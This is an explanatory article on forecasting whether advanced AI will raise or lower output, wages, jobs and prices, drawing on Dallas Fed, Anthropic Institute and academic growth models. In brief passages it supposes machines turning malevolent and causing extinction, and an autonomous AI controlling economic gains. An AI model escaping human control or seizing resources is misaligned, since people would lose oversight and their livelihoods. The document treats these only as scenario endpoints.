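# The sign of advanced AI's economic effect: what can be known in advance, and how to forecast when it is unknown

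## What it means to forecast the direction of AI's economic effect

Forecasters try to estimate how much richer or poorer artificial intelligence (AI) will make people, and how it will change the number who have work. Economists, central banks, investment banks and AI companies have published many such estimates since OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and they argue mostly about the size of the effect. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a commentary on these forecasts, reports projected additions to annual growth over a decade that range from 0.1% to 30%, all of them positive.

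The direction of an economic effect, which economists call its sign, is whether the effect is positive or negative, regardless of its size. A forecaster can be badly wrong about the size of AI's effect on output and still get the sign right. A forecaster can also know the sign for output and have no idea what it is for wages, jobs or human welfare.

### The Dallas Fed chart

In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (June 2025), Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, a regional arm of the US central bank, plotted US gross domestic product (GDP) per person from 1870 to 2050. GDP is the market value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year, and GDP per person is the usual rough gauge of living standards. US GDP per person has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1870, through two world wars, the Great Depression, and the arrival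 of electricity, the combustion engine and the computer. After 2024 the chart splits into four lines that show the whole range of possibilities.

Two of the scenarios are modest. One continues the 1.9% trend, and the other adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for ten years. Wynne and Derr took that figure from the bottom of a Goldman Sachs range of 0.3 to 3.0 points, which has a median of 1.5. After those ten years, output per person is about 3% above trend. By 2050 the gain is a few thousand dollars per person, which Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* puts at roughly $2,900. Wynne and Derr call it "not trivial but not earth shattering either".

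The other two lines depict a technological singularity, a hypothesised point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes extremely fast. In the "benign" version, machines become able to produce everything, scarcity ends, and the line rises steeply. In the other, machines turn malevolent, humanity dies out, and the line falls to zero. Thornhill remarked in the Financial Times column *Who's right about AI* that central banks rarely model human extinction.

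Growth theorists use the word singularity more narrowly, for output that grows without limit in finite time. Under ordinary exponential growth, output is finite at every date. At 2% a year, for example, it doubles every 35 years. But the growth rate could instead rise in proportion to output, if a richer economy builds more AI and the AI finds more ideas. Output Y would then follow dY/dt = aY², so Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − aY₀t). If growth starts at 2% a year, output in this equation doubles in 25 years, when growth reaches 4%, and becomes infinite in year 50. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the equation is best read as describing growth that accelerates until something outside the equation stops it.

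Wynne and Derr saw "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either extreme. In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, Richey went further and correctly objected that neither singularity line rests on a model or a regression, though Wynne and Derr had called both lines hypothetical. The lines show how far outcomes might range, but not how likely any outcome is.

The verdict on the upward extreme is also dated. In September 2026, Korinek, Jones and colleagues modelled three scenarios to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute (part of the AI company Anthropic). US growth reaches 15% a year in the largest scenario, and they concluded that nobody could yet rule out any of the three. Moll and Imas (2026) answered in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10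 to 15 years. But their preferred baseline is 4–5%, about double the growth on the Dallas Fed's modest line.

The chart also omits negative effects that fall short of catastrophe. Apart from extinction, every line sits at or above trend, so a reader might conclude that AI either helps or kills everyone. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, described a milder negative outcome in a November 2026 speech. *Fed Outlines Three Super Intelligence Scenarios for U.S. Jobs and Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarised the speech's three paths ("super intelligence" is the term for AI that a presidential order requires federal agencies to use). On the first path, workers and owners of capital share the gains and the country stays near full employment. On the second, growth is high but automation pushes unemployment up. On the third, the returns on investment disappoint, share prices fall, growth slows and unemployment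 rises, and the economy may later recover without the productivity gains that investors had paid for.

### With AI and without it

An economic effect here is the difference between an outcome with advanced AI and the same outcome without it. Economists call the path without AI the counterfactual. If an economy grows 2.0% a year with AI but would have grown 2.5% a year without it, AI's effect is negative even though people there see the economy grow. Starting from 100, output after ten years is 121.9 instead of 128.0, nearly 5% lower. An economy can also be in recession while AI's effect on it is positive, if the recession would have been deeper without AI.

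Wynne and Derr describe the Dallas Fed's trend line as a future in which AI is the latest of many technologies that keep living standards rising at the historical rate, whereas Moneywise describes it as growth with no AI effect. On Wynne and Derr's description, growth without AI might well have dropped below 1.9%, and AI that kept growth on the trend line would have a positive effect. They cite a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and coauthors that documented falling productivity among researchers in a wide range of areas, which is one reason to expect growth to slow if nothing offsets the decline.

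Korinek and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by measuring each scenario against an economy without AI that grows 2% a year. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that US GDP in January 2030 would be $33.56 trillion without AI, $34.10 trillion in the modest scenario, $36.34 trillion in the substantial one and $44.44 trillion in the extreme one. AI therefore adds roughly $0.5 trillion, $2.8 trillion and $10.9 trillion in the three scenarios. GDP rises in all four cases, so an observer can't tell the sign of AI's effect from rising GDP alone.

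In the extreme scenario, the pay of workers in cognitive occupations (managers, professionals, sales and office staff) is 11.5% lower in 2030 than it would have been without AI. Yet it is only slightly lower than it was in mid-2026, because without AI it would have risen by around 2% a year. A worker comparing payslips would notice a few flat years rather than the 11.5% loss caused by AI.

A forecast of the sign of AI's effect on GDP is harder to check than a forecast of GDP itself. Statisticians will publish GDP for 2030, so anyone can score a forecast of its level. But AI's effect is the difference between that figure and what GDP would have been without AI, which can only be estimated. Two people who agree on every published number could therefore still disagree about the sign.

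### Which outcome, whose, and when

AI's effect on the economy has no single sign, because AI can raise some economic outcomes and lower others. Suppose AI doubles output from 100 to 200 while the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, falls from 60% to 25%. Workers' total pay is output times the labour share, so it falls from 60 to 50. With doubled output, total pay falls only if the labour share ends below 30%.

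In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as it would be without AI. GDP is about a third higher, but the labour share falls from 60% to 45%, and 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60. Capital owners receive nearly the whole gain.

| Outcome in 2030, extreme scenario | Difference from the no-AI path |
|---|---|
| GDP | +32.4% |
| Capital income | +81.4% |
| Total labour income | +0.5% |
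| Average wage of people in work | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | +33.6% |

Within a single model, scenario and year, AI's effect can be a large gain, a loss or close to zero, depending on the measure. The average wage rises by almost 10%, but total labour income hardly changes because fewer people are earning. Unemployment reaches 11.9%, compared with 3.8% without AI. Whether AI "raises wages" in this scenario can't be answered without specifying the measure.

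Forecasters also use indicators such as total factor productivity (TFP) and labour force participation, which need careful interpretation. TFP growth is the growth in output that added labour and capital do not explain, and it serves as a proxy for improvements in technology and organisation. In the extreme scenario, TFP is 13.4% above its no-AI path, well short of the gain in GDP, and much of the rest of that gain comes from a 56% larger capital stock. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Even when the data are clear, a fall in participation is ambiguous, because people may leave the labour force when they are rich enough to retire early or when they give up hope of finding work.

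Welfare, in the economist's sense, is how well off people are overall, including their income, health, leisure, security and chance of staying alive. GDP per person is a poor measure of it in extreme cases. If a disaster killed half the population and cut output by a third, GDP per person would rise by a third. If everyone died, it would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the Dallas Fed's extinction line is only a drawing convention. GDP per person and welfare can also diverge in less extreme cases. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which about half of the studies were positive about AI's impact on wellbeing and half were negative. The studies were most positive about income, cognitive capabilities and health, and most negative about inequality, social relationships and employment. Such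 a split is partly a disagreement about which outcomes matter.

The sign also depends on whose outcome is being forecast. In the table above, an electrician and an office manager fare very differently, as do pensioners with and without shares. Warsh said in an August 2026 speech, published by the Federal Reserve, that it is not obvious whether the returns will go to AI labs, chipmakers, energy producers and cloud providers, or over time to other businesses and consumers.

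The sign of the effect can also depend on the date. For example, a wage of 100 in 2026 might grow 1% a year without AI, but with AI fall to 90 by 2030 and then grow 3% a year. AI's effect on the wage would be negative in 2030 (90 against 104) and 2035 (104 against 109), but positive by 2040 (121 against 115). A forecaster who predicts a negative effect in 2030 and one who predicts a positive effect in 2040 would both be right, and a worker who retires in 2035 would experience only the loss.

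The direction of AI's effect on inflation may depend on the period being forecast. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, reports that Warsh has in the past promoted AI as a way for the economy to grow without worsening inflation. Many of his colleagues blame data centre construction for rising prices now, because it has sharply raised demand for chips, electronic components, electricity and copper. Both claims can hold if AI pushes prices up while companies build it and down once other firms use it well. In a February speech about jobs, Fed governor Michael Barr similarly said that the long-run effects are likely to be "profoundly positive", but that AI may disrupt labour markets and harm some workers in the short term (Federal Reserve, 2026).

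### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A conditional forecast assumes that a stated scenario comes true, while an unconditional forecast is a forecaster's overall expectation across every possible AI path, each weighted by how likely they think it is. For example, a person can accept the conditional forecast "If AI can do half of all tasks by 2030, GDP will be a third higher" while thinking the condition absurd.

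Getting from one kind to the other takes probabilities. The unconditional expectation is the sum, over all scenarios, of each scenario's probability times the effect in that scenario. Suppose a forecaster gives 86% to slow progress, in which AI raises total pay by 1%, and 14% to fast progress, in which AI cuts it by 10%. The average is 0.86 − 1.40, or about −0.5%. The likeliest sign is positive and the expected sign is negative, and a forecaster who reports only one of them misleads. (The effects here are invented. The 14% is what economists gave to an exceptionally rapid scenario in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, while predicting that the main indicators would stay near trend overall.)

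Many published numbers have no probabilities attached. Korinek and colleagues, for example, assign none to their scenarios. Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*, quotes Warsh calling the Fed's work "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" and adding that the most accurate outcome is probably one nobody on the staff has drawn. Policymakers can use such scenarios to rehearse a response, but they can't determine the overall sign of AI's economic effect from them without weights.

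Technologists and economists disagree partly because their forecasts assume different conditions. O'Neill and colleagues compared five published scenarios for world GDP per person, ranging from an intelligence explosion to extinction, and traced the gap mostly to one assumption. The high estimates assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, will be built and then improve itself. The low ones are based only on the capabilities of recent models and assume slow adoption. But some of the disagreement is about economics. Moll and Imas think the explosion in capabilities is already happening and still expect 4–5% growth.

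### Three reasons a sign may be unknown

Even after a forecaster has specified the outcome, the people, the date and the comparison, the sign of the effect can remain unknown. It may depend on opposing mechanisms of unknown strength, on a small chance of an enormous loss, or on choices that nobody has made yet. Better data help a great deal in estimating the strength of the mechanisms, less in estimating the chance of an enormous loss, and hardly at all in predicting the choices.

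Opposing mechanisms are the most familiar difficulty. Derr and Wynne (2025) wrote in *Will AI replace your job?* that the effect on workers will depend on how far AI augments their tasks and how far it automates them. Both happen at once, and the sign of the total depends on which is stronger. Korinek and colleagues found a less obvious case, in which the sign of the wage effect depends on the elasticity of capital supply, the percentage by which the stock of machines, buildings and computers grows when the price of renting it rises by 1%. When they re-ran the extreme scenario with an elasticity of 1, the average wage in 2030 was 9.2% below its no-AI path. It was 9.7% above at 3, their standard value, and 18.3% above at 6.

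AI makes firms want more capital. If builders can supply it easily, it stays cheap and most of the gain reaches workers as higher wages. If they cannot, the people who already own capital charge more for it and keep the gain. Nobody has measured the elasticity of capital supply for this situation, so it is unknown whether the average wage would rise or fall. GDP, however, ends between 21% and 43% above the no-AI path at every elasticity tested.

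Wages that adjust slowly can also reverse the sign of AI's effect on pay. When Korinek and colleagues assumed very rigid wages, cognitive pay in the extreme scenario came out 2.8% above its no-AI path instead of 11.5% below. But unemployment among cognitive workers rose to 24%. The harm appeared in unemployment instead of wages, so a forecaster who tracked only wages would have recorded an improvement.

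If AI carries a small chance of an enormous loss, a forecaster may be quite sure of the most likely sign of its effect but unsure of the sign of the average effect. A 10% gain in output, for example, does not make up for a risk of losing everything if that risk is above about 9%. More data on wages or adoption would not settle the matter, because the dispute is about the probability of something that has never happened. Wynne and Derr fairly note that empirical evidence is scant, but the steady trend from 1870 to 2024 is only weak evidence that the risk is small, because that record could not contain a human extinction, whatever the odds had been. Most growth models do not help either. Korinek and colleagues state that their model leaves out catastrophic risk, so its positive sign for GDP is conditional on AI staying under control.

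The sign also depends on choices that have not been made yet, so there is no fact about them to discover. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers' total pay is 31% below its no-AI path. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore those workers' income and leave everyone else more than 20% ahead. So the sign for a large part of the workforce could depend on a vote in Congress. Korinek and colleagues also note that no government has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology, and that the regions hit by Chinese import competition mostly went uncompensated. This is a reason to put the chance that Congress would approve such a transfer well below 50%. O'Neill and colleagues extend the point to whole economic systems, arguing from incentives that AGI is more likely to bring massive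 inequality under capitalism, and more likely to bring abundance for all in an economy that aims at wellbeing rather than growth. They do not estimate how much more likely either outcome is.

A forecast can also change the choice it depends on. If a widely read forecast that office workers' incomes will fall persuades legislators to pass the transfer, those incomes will not fall, and the forecast will look wrong because legislators acted on it. Forecasters can guard against this by giving separate income forecasts with and without the transfer, plus the probability that it passes.

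## What economic models settle about output, wages and prices

Most economists who estimate AI's effect on output use a task-based model. They treat the economy as a list of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history, and assume that firms give each task to workers or to capital (machines, buildings and computers), whichever is cheaper. AI can automate a task, so that a computer does it instead of a worker, or augment the worker, who then does it faster. Either way the task costs less, and economists add up the savings across all tasks.

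### Output

While the savings are small, TFP rises by roughly the share of the economy's spending that goes on the affected work, times the average saving on that work. Korinek and colleagues split this into four factors: labour's share of income, the share of tasks that AI can affect, the fraction of the time that people actually use AI for those tasks, and the saving each time. In their substantial scenario for 2030 the product is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. (They measure savings in logarithms, and 0.45 means that the work costs 36% less.)

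In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used the same kind of calculation and got a much smaller estimate. He expected AI to raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years, AI Frontiers reports, because it would reach only about 5% of output. Together, these figures imply an average saving of around 14% on the work that AI does reach. Acemoglu got the 5% by dividing tasks into easy and hard ones. Transcribing audio is easy because the steps are clear and anyone can check the result. Diagnosing a cough or teaching a class of teenagers is hard because success depends on context, and he expected AI to do no better at such tasks than imitate the average person.

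Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu in the same year but reached a very different estimate because they chose different inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two. Acemoglu's estimate is now more useful as a lower bound than as a central estimate. Korinek and colleagues designed their modest scenario to be close to it, but even in that scenario TFP is 0.7% above its no-AI path by January 2030, several years earlier than Acemoglu projected.

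The inputs determine the size of the gain, but the total can't be negative, because every term in the sum is a saving and firms use AI only where it saves them money. A firm that finds AI more expensive than its staff can switch back. It may make some costly mistakes first (economists call the resulting dip and recovery in measured productivity a J-curve), but it has no reason to keep making them. GDP rises by more than TFP because cheaper work makes it worth adding capital. In the substantial scenario, TFP is 3.1% higher than without AI and GDP is 8.3% higher.

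AI could still lower output in a few ways. Firms count only their own savings, so a tool that saves a firm money while helping fraudsters rob its customers could lose the economy more than it brings in. In 2012, Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff described a slower route, in which smart machines cut the wages of the young. The young do much of the economy's new saving, so each generation has less to invest and the capital stock shrinks. This happens only if the machines' owners save little of what they gain, so it is possible but not a likely default. In an early version of their review of the field, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek also listed a lower growth rate, even a negative one, among the possible effects of AI.

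The most extreme outcome on the same list is infinite output in finite time, which growth theorists call a singularity. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) surveys the models that produce such growth. Nearly all of them depend on the fact that computers, unlike people, can be produced at will. If AI can replace workers, an economy can expand its workforce by investing in it, and can invest more as it grows.

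Whether growth then explodes depends on how much AI can do. Let A be the stock of ideas, and suppose society spends a fixed share of output Y on research. Ideas then grow at a rate proportional to Y/A^β, where β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock grows. Korinek and colleagues put β near 3, based on Bloom and coauthors' work on falling research productivity. Suppose first that AI does the research but production still needs a fixed number of people. Output is then proportional to A, so ideas grow at a rate proportional to A/A³, or 1/A². That rate falls as A rises, so the burst of growth dies out.

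If machines can do all the work, including building more machines, output is proportional to A × K, where K is the stock of machines and grows at a rate proportional to A. More ideas make the stock of machines grow faster, and more machines find more ideas. However large β is, the growth in machines eventually more than offsets the growing difficulty of research, and growth speeds up without limit, as in the equation dY/dt = aY². In this simple version, then, automated research causes an explosion only if AI automates production as well. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where physical tasks still hold research back, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI.

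Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), of the research institute Epoch AI, examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation. They concluded that none decisively rules it out and that growth ten times faster than today's is plausible once AI can broadly replace human labour. Epoch AI later simulated the idea in a model called GATE. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reported that growth in GATE can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. When they added frictions, including a pessimistic assumption that displaced workers never move to other tasks, growth was still 12% at 40% automation.

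GATE's default path has the world economy growing 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about fifty times the headline commitments of around $500 billion. They took this as a hint that investment is too low, but admitted that investors may see something that GATE leaves out. A gap this large is better evidence for the second explanation. GATE does not model robotics or the slow spread of technology through firms, and including them would lower the investment it implies.

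Those who expect slower growth usually point to bottlenecks, which *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) calls weak links. Each person has access to about 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but productivity has risen far less because people still have to do the tasks that computers can't. When tasks complement each other, the slowest ones limit total output. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, and a value below 1 means that more of one task is a poor replacement for another. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5. At that value, if labour is the only other input and AI does a share s of tasks for free, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s)².

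| Share of tasks AI does for free | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 |
| 30% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 100 |
| 100% | no limit |

Perfect and costless automation of 30% of tasks therefore doubles output once. This adds about 7 percentage points to annual growth if it takes ten years, and about 2.4 if it takes thirty. Potlogea and Ho use an elasticity of about 0.6, so their growth rates above 20% come mostly from AI taking over tasks quickly, not from weaker bottlenecks. Jones, who also co-wrote the Anthropic Institute paper, thinks growth could well accelerate but that weak links will slow the acceleration. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) interprets Jones's article more definitely, as its title suggests.

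Moll and Imas dispute several forecasts of double-digit growth from AI insiders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote of 30% or more, and an Anthropic researcher advised people to expect the economy to double within a year at some point in the 2030s. Moll and Imas argue that even exploding capabilities turn into GDP through slow and sometimes counterintuitive economic forces, with "long and variable lags". They limit this claim to the next 10 to 15 years. They also point out that even Anthropic's own model produces double-digit growth only in its extreme scenario.

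Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol, is the tendency of spending to shift towards whatever stays expensive. Suppose that AI raises productivity by 50% a year in an industry that takes 10% of spending. At first this adds about 4 points to the economy's growth. But as the industry's prices fall, people spend less of their income on it. With an elasticity of 0.5, its share of spending falls to about 4% after five years, and its contribution to growth falls to about 1.6 points, even though its productivity is still growing by 50% a year.

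The formula behind the table also gives a rough estimate of how much automation Moll and Imas must expect. Lifting growth from 2% to 4–5% for 15 years would require AI to take over some 14–20% of tasks at no cost, and holding it at 10% for as long would require about 45%. Growth of 10% would therefore be unsurprising if AI and robots did half of all work by 2040, but Moll and Imas are more likely to be right if hospitals, schools and building sites change slowly. Slow change looks more probable for the next decade, since most of the economy's tasks are physical or are done in institutions that adopt new technology slowly. AI's progress in software and mathematics is weak evidence about how fast either will change.

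All these estimates are above zero, from Acemoglu's 0.71% in a decade to GATE's 23% in a single year. The disputes are about how many tasks AI will reach, how fast, and how much the remaining tasks will slow the others, none of which changes the sign. But all the models also assume that people remain in charge, with firms deciding what AI does and humans owning the machines and receiving the income. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, state this condition openly, limiting their conclusions to "human-aligned" AI. Even then, they expect that a narrow group of owners will probably capture the gains unless governments redistribute them, and that the AI itself might even control them. In their accounts, a country's residents are no better off if the income goes to foreigners than if it goes to an autonomous AI. GDP could then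 rise sharply while residents received none of it, and in the extinction outcomes that some models include, discussed later, nobody is left to receive it.

### Why wages can go either way

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) summarises three effects of automation on workers that Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish. Machines take over some tasks (the displacement effect), cheaper production and a richer economy raise demand for labour (the productivity effect), and new tasks for people appear (the reinstatement effect). Only displacement hurts workers, and it does so through the price of capital.

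Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which workers receive 60 and the owners of capital 40. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, AI performs 12% of workers' former tasks and automates three quarters of these, so 9% of labour's tasks move to computers. New tasks make up for a quarter of the loss. Firms want much more capital, which raises the rent they pay for it by about 4.5%, assuming an elasticity of capital supply of 3. Workers get whatever part of the total saving is left after the owners of capital collect their higher rent.

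The table shows this calculation, using the paper's approximate equations, for the paper's saving of 36% and for a saving of only about 10% on the same tasks.

| Economy with an income of 100 | AI makes the work 36% cheaper | AI makes the work 10% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Total saving | 3.24 | 0.72 |
| Extra rent to owners of capital | 1.80 | 1.77 |
| Left for workers | +1.44 | −1.05 |
| Change in the wage | +2.4% | −1.7% |

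The extra rent is almost the same in both columns, because it depends mainly on how many tasks move to machines. The saving depends on how good the machines are. AI that is only slightly cheaper than a person takes the same jobs and leaves much less to share out. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so automation". So mediocre AI that firms adopt widely may be worse for wages than excellent AI. Output rises in both columns, by roughly 9% and 6%, because firms add capital either way. (Korinek and colleagues' exact solution for the first case is a wage gain of 1.9%.)

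As in the extreme scenario, the supply of capital alone can determine whether AI raises or lowers the average wage. When Korinek and colleagues re-ran the substantial scenario with a capital supply elasticity of 1, the average wage fell 1.6% below its no-AI path. With an elasticity of 6 it rose 3.7% above that path, and with unlimited capital at an unchanged return it rose 5.6% above. By their formula, the effect changes sign at an elasticity of about 1.3 in this scenario. They chose an elasticity of 3, which is half of an estimate for the very long run, and they acknowledge that it is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. Their justification is that companies can build computing capacity in a year or two with money from all over the world. That is reasonable for chips but less so for power stations and grid connections.

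In the least favorable combination of assumptions, AI is as capable as in the substantial scenario, but firms automate nine tenths of what it can do, no new tasks appear and capital is scarce. GDP is still 7.2% higher in 2030, but workers' total income is lower by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP. Restoring cognitive workers' income through a transfer would take 84% of the economy's gain.

### When workers as a whole must gain

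Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning proved in 2019 that, under fairly general conditions, new technology can't make workers as a whole worse off. They assume that firms compete, that returns to scale are constant (doubling every input doubles output), and that labour is the only input the economy can't produce more of. They also assume that the return on capital ends up where it started, as it does in the long run if savers supply as much capital as firms want at the usual return. For the average wage to rise, new technology also must not make investment goods, such as machines, more expensive relative to consumer goods.

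Competition drives the price of a product down to its cost, which consists of wages and payments for capital. A new technology lowers the cost at the old wages, so firms temporarily make extra profit. They expand and compete for inputs until that profit is gone. If the return on capital goes back to its old level and machines cost no more than before, the average wage must rise to absorb the gain, though some groups of workers can still lose. In the table above, the extra rent in the second row would then be zero and workers would get the whole saving.

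If wages fall under partial automation, then, one of the conditions has failed, usually because capital has not yet adjusted. The adjustment can take decades, long enough to leave a cohort of workers permanently worse off. Market power can also cause a wage loss, since a firm without competitors may keep its savings instead of lowering prices.

The argument depends on the return on capital going back to its old level, and under full automation that doesn't happen even in the long run. Once machines can make everything, including more machines, for less than the old price, a firm can earn a profit without hiring anyone. Higher wages can't eliminate that profit, because the firm pays none. Instead, the return on capital rises as investors bid for machines, and it stays up. If energy, land or chip-making capacity also runs short, labour is no longer the only scarce input, and the owners of those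 other inputs share the gain or take all of it.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Donghyun Suh, 2024) models the path between these two worlds, where, as Ruan summarises it, wages may rise, stagnate or collapse. The model ranks tasks by complexity, and machines learn to do increasingly complex ones. Wages depend on a race between automation, which crowds workers into fewer tasks, and the build-up of capital, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages can rise forever. If human abilities have a limit and machines reach it, wages rise for a time and then collapse. They may start to fall before machines reach that limit if automation outpaces investment. Anthropic cites the paper for scenarios in which output doubles while wages collapse.

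The table of weak links shows why the rise in wages can be deceptive. When AI does 90% of tasks for free, the workers who do the last 10% are extremely scarce and earn 100 times their original wage. If a machine then learns to do those tasks for twice the original wage, their pay falls by 98%, because no employer will pay them more than the machine costs. They still earn double their original wage, so AI's effect on their wage might be positive, but it won't feel that way to them. Rising wages during the transition are also no evidence against a later collapse, since both happen in this model.

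Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) describes where such an economy might settle. He separates bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from supplementary work, which people value but growth can continue without. As computing power expands, computers take over all of the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the supplementary work. A person's wage approaches the cost of the computing power that could do the same job. Labour's share of income approaches zero, though wages need not. If replacing an accountant takes computing power that rents for $60,000 a year, the accountant can earn up to $60,000, and if the rent drops to $600, so does the pay. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because that depends on how efficient AI becomes and what else people want computers for.

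Growiec and colleagues trace the shares of income through the same stages. If AI remains a tool that people must operate, labour's share settles at a positive level and AI's share shrinks to zero. If AI can do all essential tasks, the scarcest input is the physical capital it runs on (computers and robots), and the share going to the owners of that capital rises towards 100%. They add that a shortage of robots may favour manual workers over office workers for a while.

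The models settle less about wages than about output. The average wage should rise if AI automates part of the economy's work and capital has time to catch up. Over a few years, or after full automation, it could rise or fall, depending on numbers that nobody has measured.

### The Anthropic Institute scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory, is the most detailed attempt so far to quantify these effects for the next few years. The Anthropic Institute published it, and Korinek is Anthropic's head of transformative AI economic studies, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026). Anthropic sells AI, so readers may want to use the public scenario explorer to check the assumptions for optimism. However, its warnings about unemployment are unlikely to help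 Anthropic sell AI, and several prominent economists, including Acemoglu and Moll, commented on the paper.

The model economy has two groups of workers. AI can affect the tasks of cognitive occupations, which account for 62% of employment, but not those of other occupations. Displaced office workers have to search for jobs in the other group, where employers are less likely to hire them, a handicap estimated from US survey data on who switches occupation. Cognitive wages close half of the gap to their market-clearing level each year. All three scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026. AI could then affect 14% of the economy's tasks, judging by how people use Anthropic's model Claude at work, and workers used AI for about a tenth of the instances of those tasks, so AI was performing roughly 1.4% of the economy's work.

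The scenarios differ in how far those figures rise by January 2030 and in how disruptive AI is along the way.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI work that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
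| GDP growth in the final year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, against no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, against no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other jobs, against no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

On its web page *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic compares the modest scenario to the internet and describes the substantial one as bigger than the internet or the railroad. In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30% of the economy's work, and the economy grows fast enough to double income per person every five years. Cognitive employment falls by 21.5%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

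GDP and the wage in other occupations rise in all three columns, and the labour share falls in all three. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that income shifts towards investors in every scenario. Only the cognitive wage changes sign, rising slightly in the first column, falling slightly in the second and falling heavily in the third. Total labour income is 0.6%, 1.4% and 0.5% above its no-AI path, so the most powerful AI does not give workers the largest gain. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, cites the 0.5% figure to argue that labour income need not fall when the labour share does. His arithmetic is right, although workers in the extreme scenario gain very little.

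The fall in cognitive pay depends heavily on how quickly wages adjust. If cognitive wages adjust at once in the extreme scenario, they end 42% below their no-AI path and hardly any cognitive workers are out of work. The paper's half-and-half assumption splits the effect between lower pay and lost jobs. The size of the pay cut is therefore a much weaker finding than the fall in demand for cognitive work.

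The model's omissions push its results in different directions. It leaves out robotics, so the 34% wage gain for electricians, carers and builders depends on machines not learning physical work before 2030. The paper calls its estimate of AI's effect on research a lower bound, and the model can't produce a singularity. The model leaves out the fall in demand that might follow if many people lost their incomes at once, which could make output and employment worse. Faster growth could also raise the return on capital substantially, which the model doesn't include. In its equations, each 1% rise in the rent on capital lowers the wage by two thirds of a percent, so the average wage gains in the table are probably too high.

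The model was also run on survey answers from 10,980 US adults about how capable, widespread and disruptive they expect AI to be. The typical answer produces GDP 8.6% above the no-AI path in 2030, almost the same as the substantial scenario. Answers varied widely, and about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time on a task that suits it.

### Prices: up first, down later

Productivity gains eventually lower inflation because the same spending is spread over more goods. If total spending grows 4% a year and output grows 2%, prices rise about 2% a year. If AI raises output growth to 3% and spending growth stays at 4%, inflation drops to about 1%. But people can increase their spending before the expected gains arrive. If spending grows 5% while output still grows 2%, inflation is about 3%.

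Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Serdar Ozkan tested this order of events in the St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026), using a standard model of the US economy. In their simulation, households and firms learn that productivity will be substantially higher in four quarters. Households start spending their future pay rises, and firms invest a little more to prepare. The economy's capacity has not yet grown, so this extra demand pushes output and inflation above normal, and the Fed raises interest rates. When the productivity gains arrive, the economy can produce more, inflation falls back towards the Fed's 2% target, and the Fed can cut rates.

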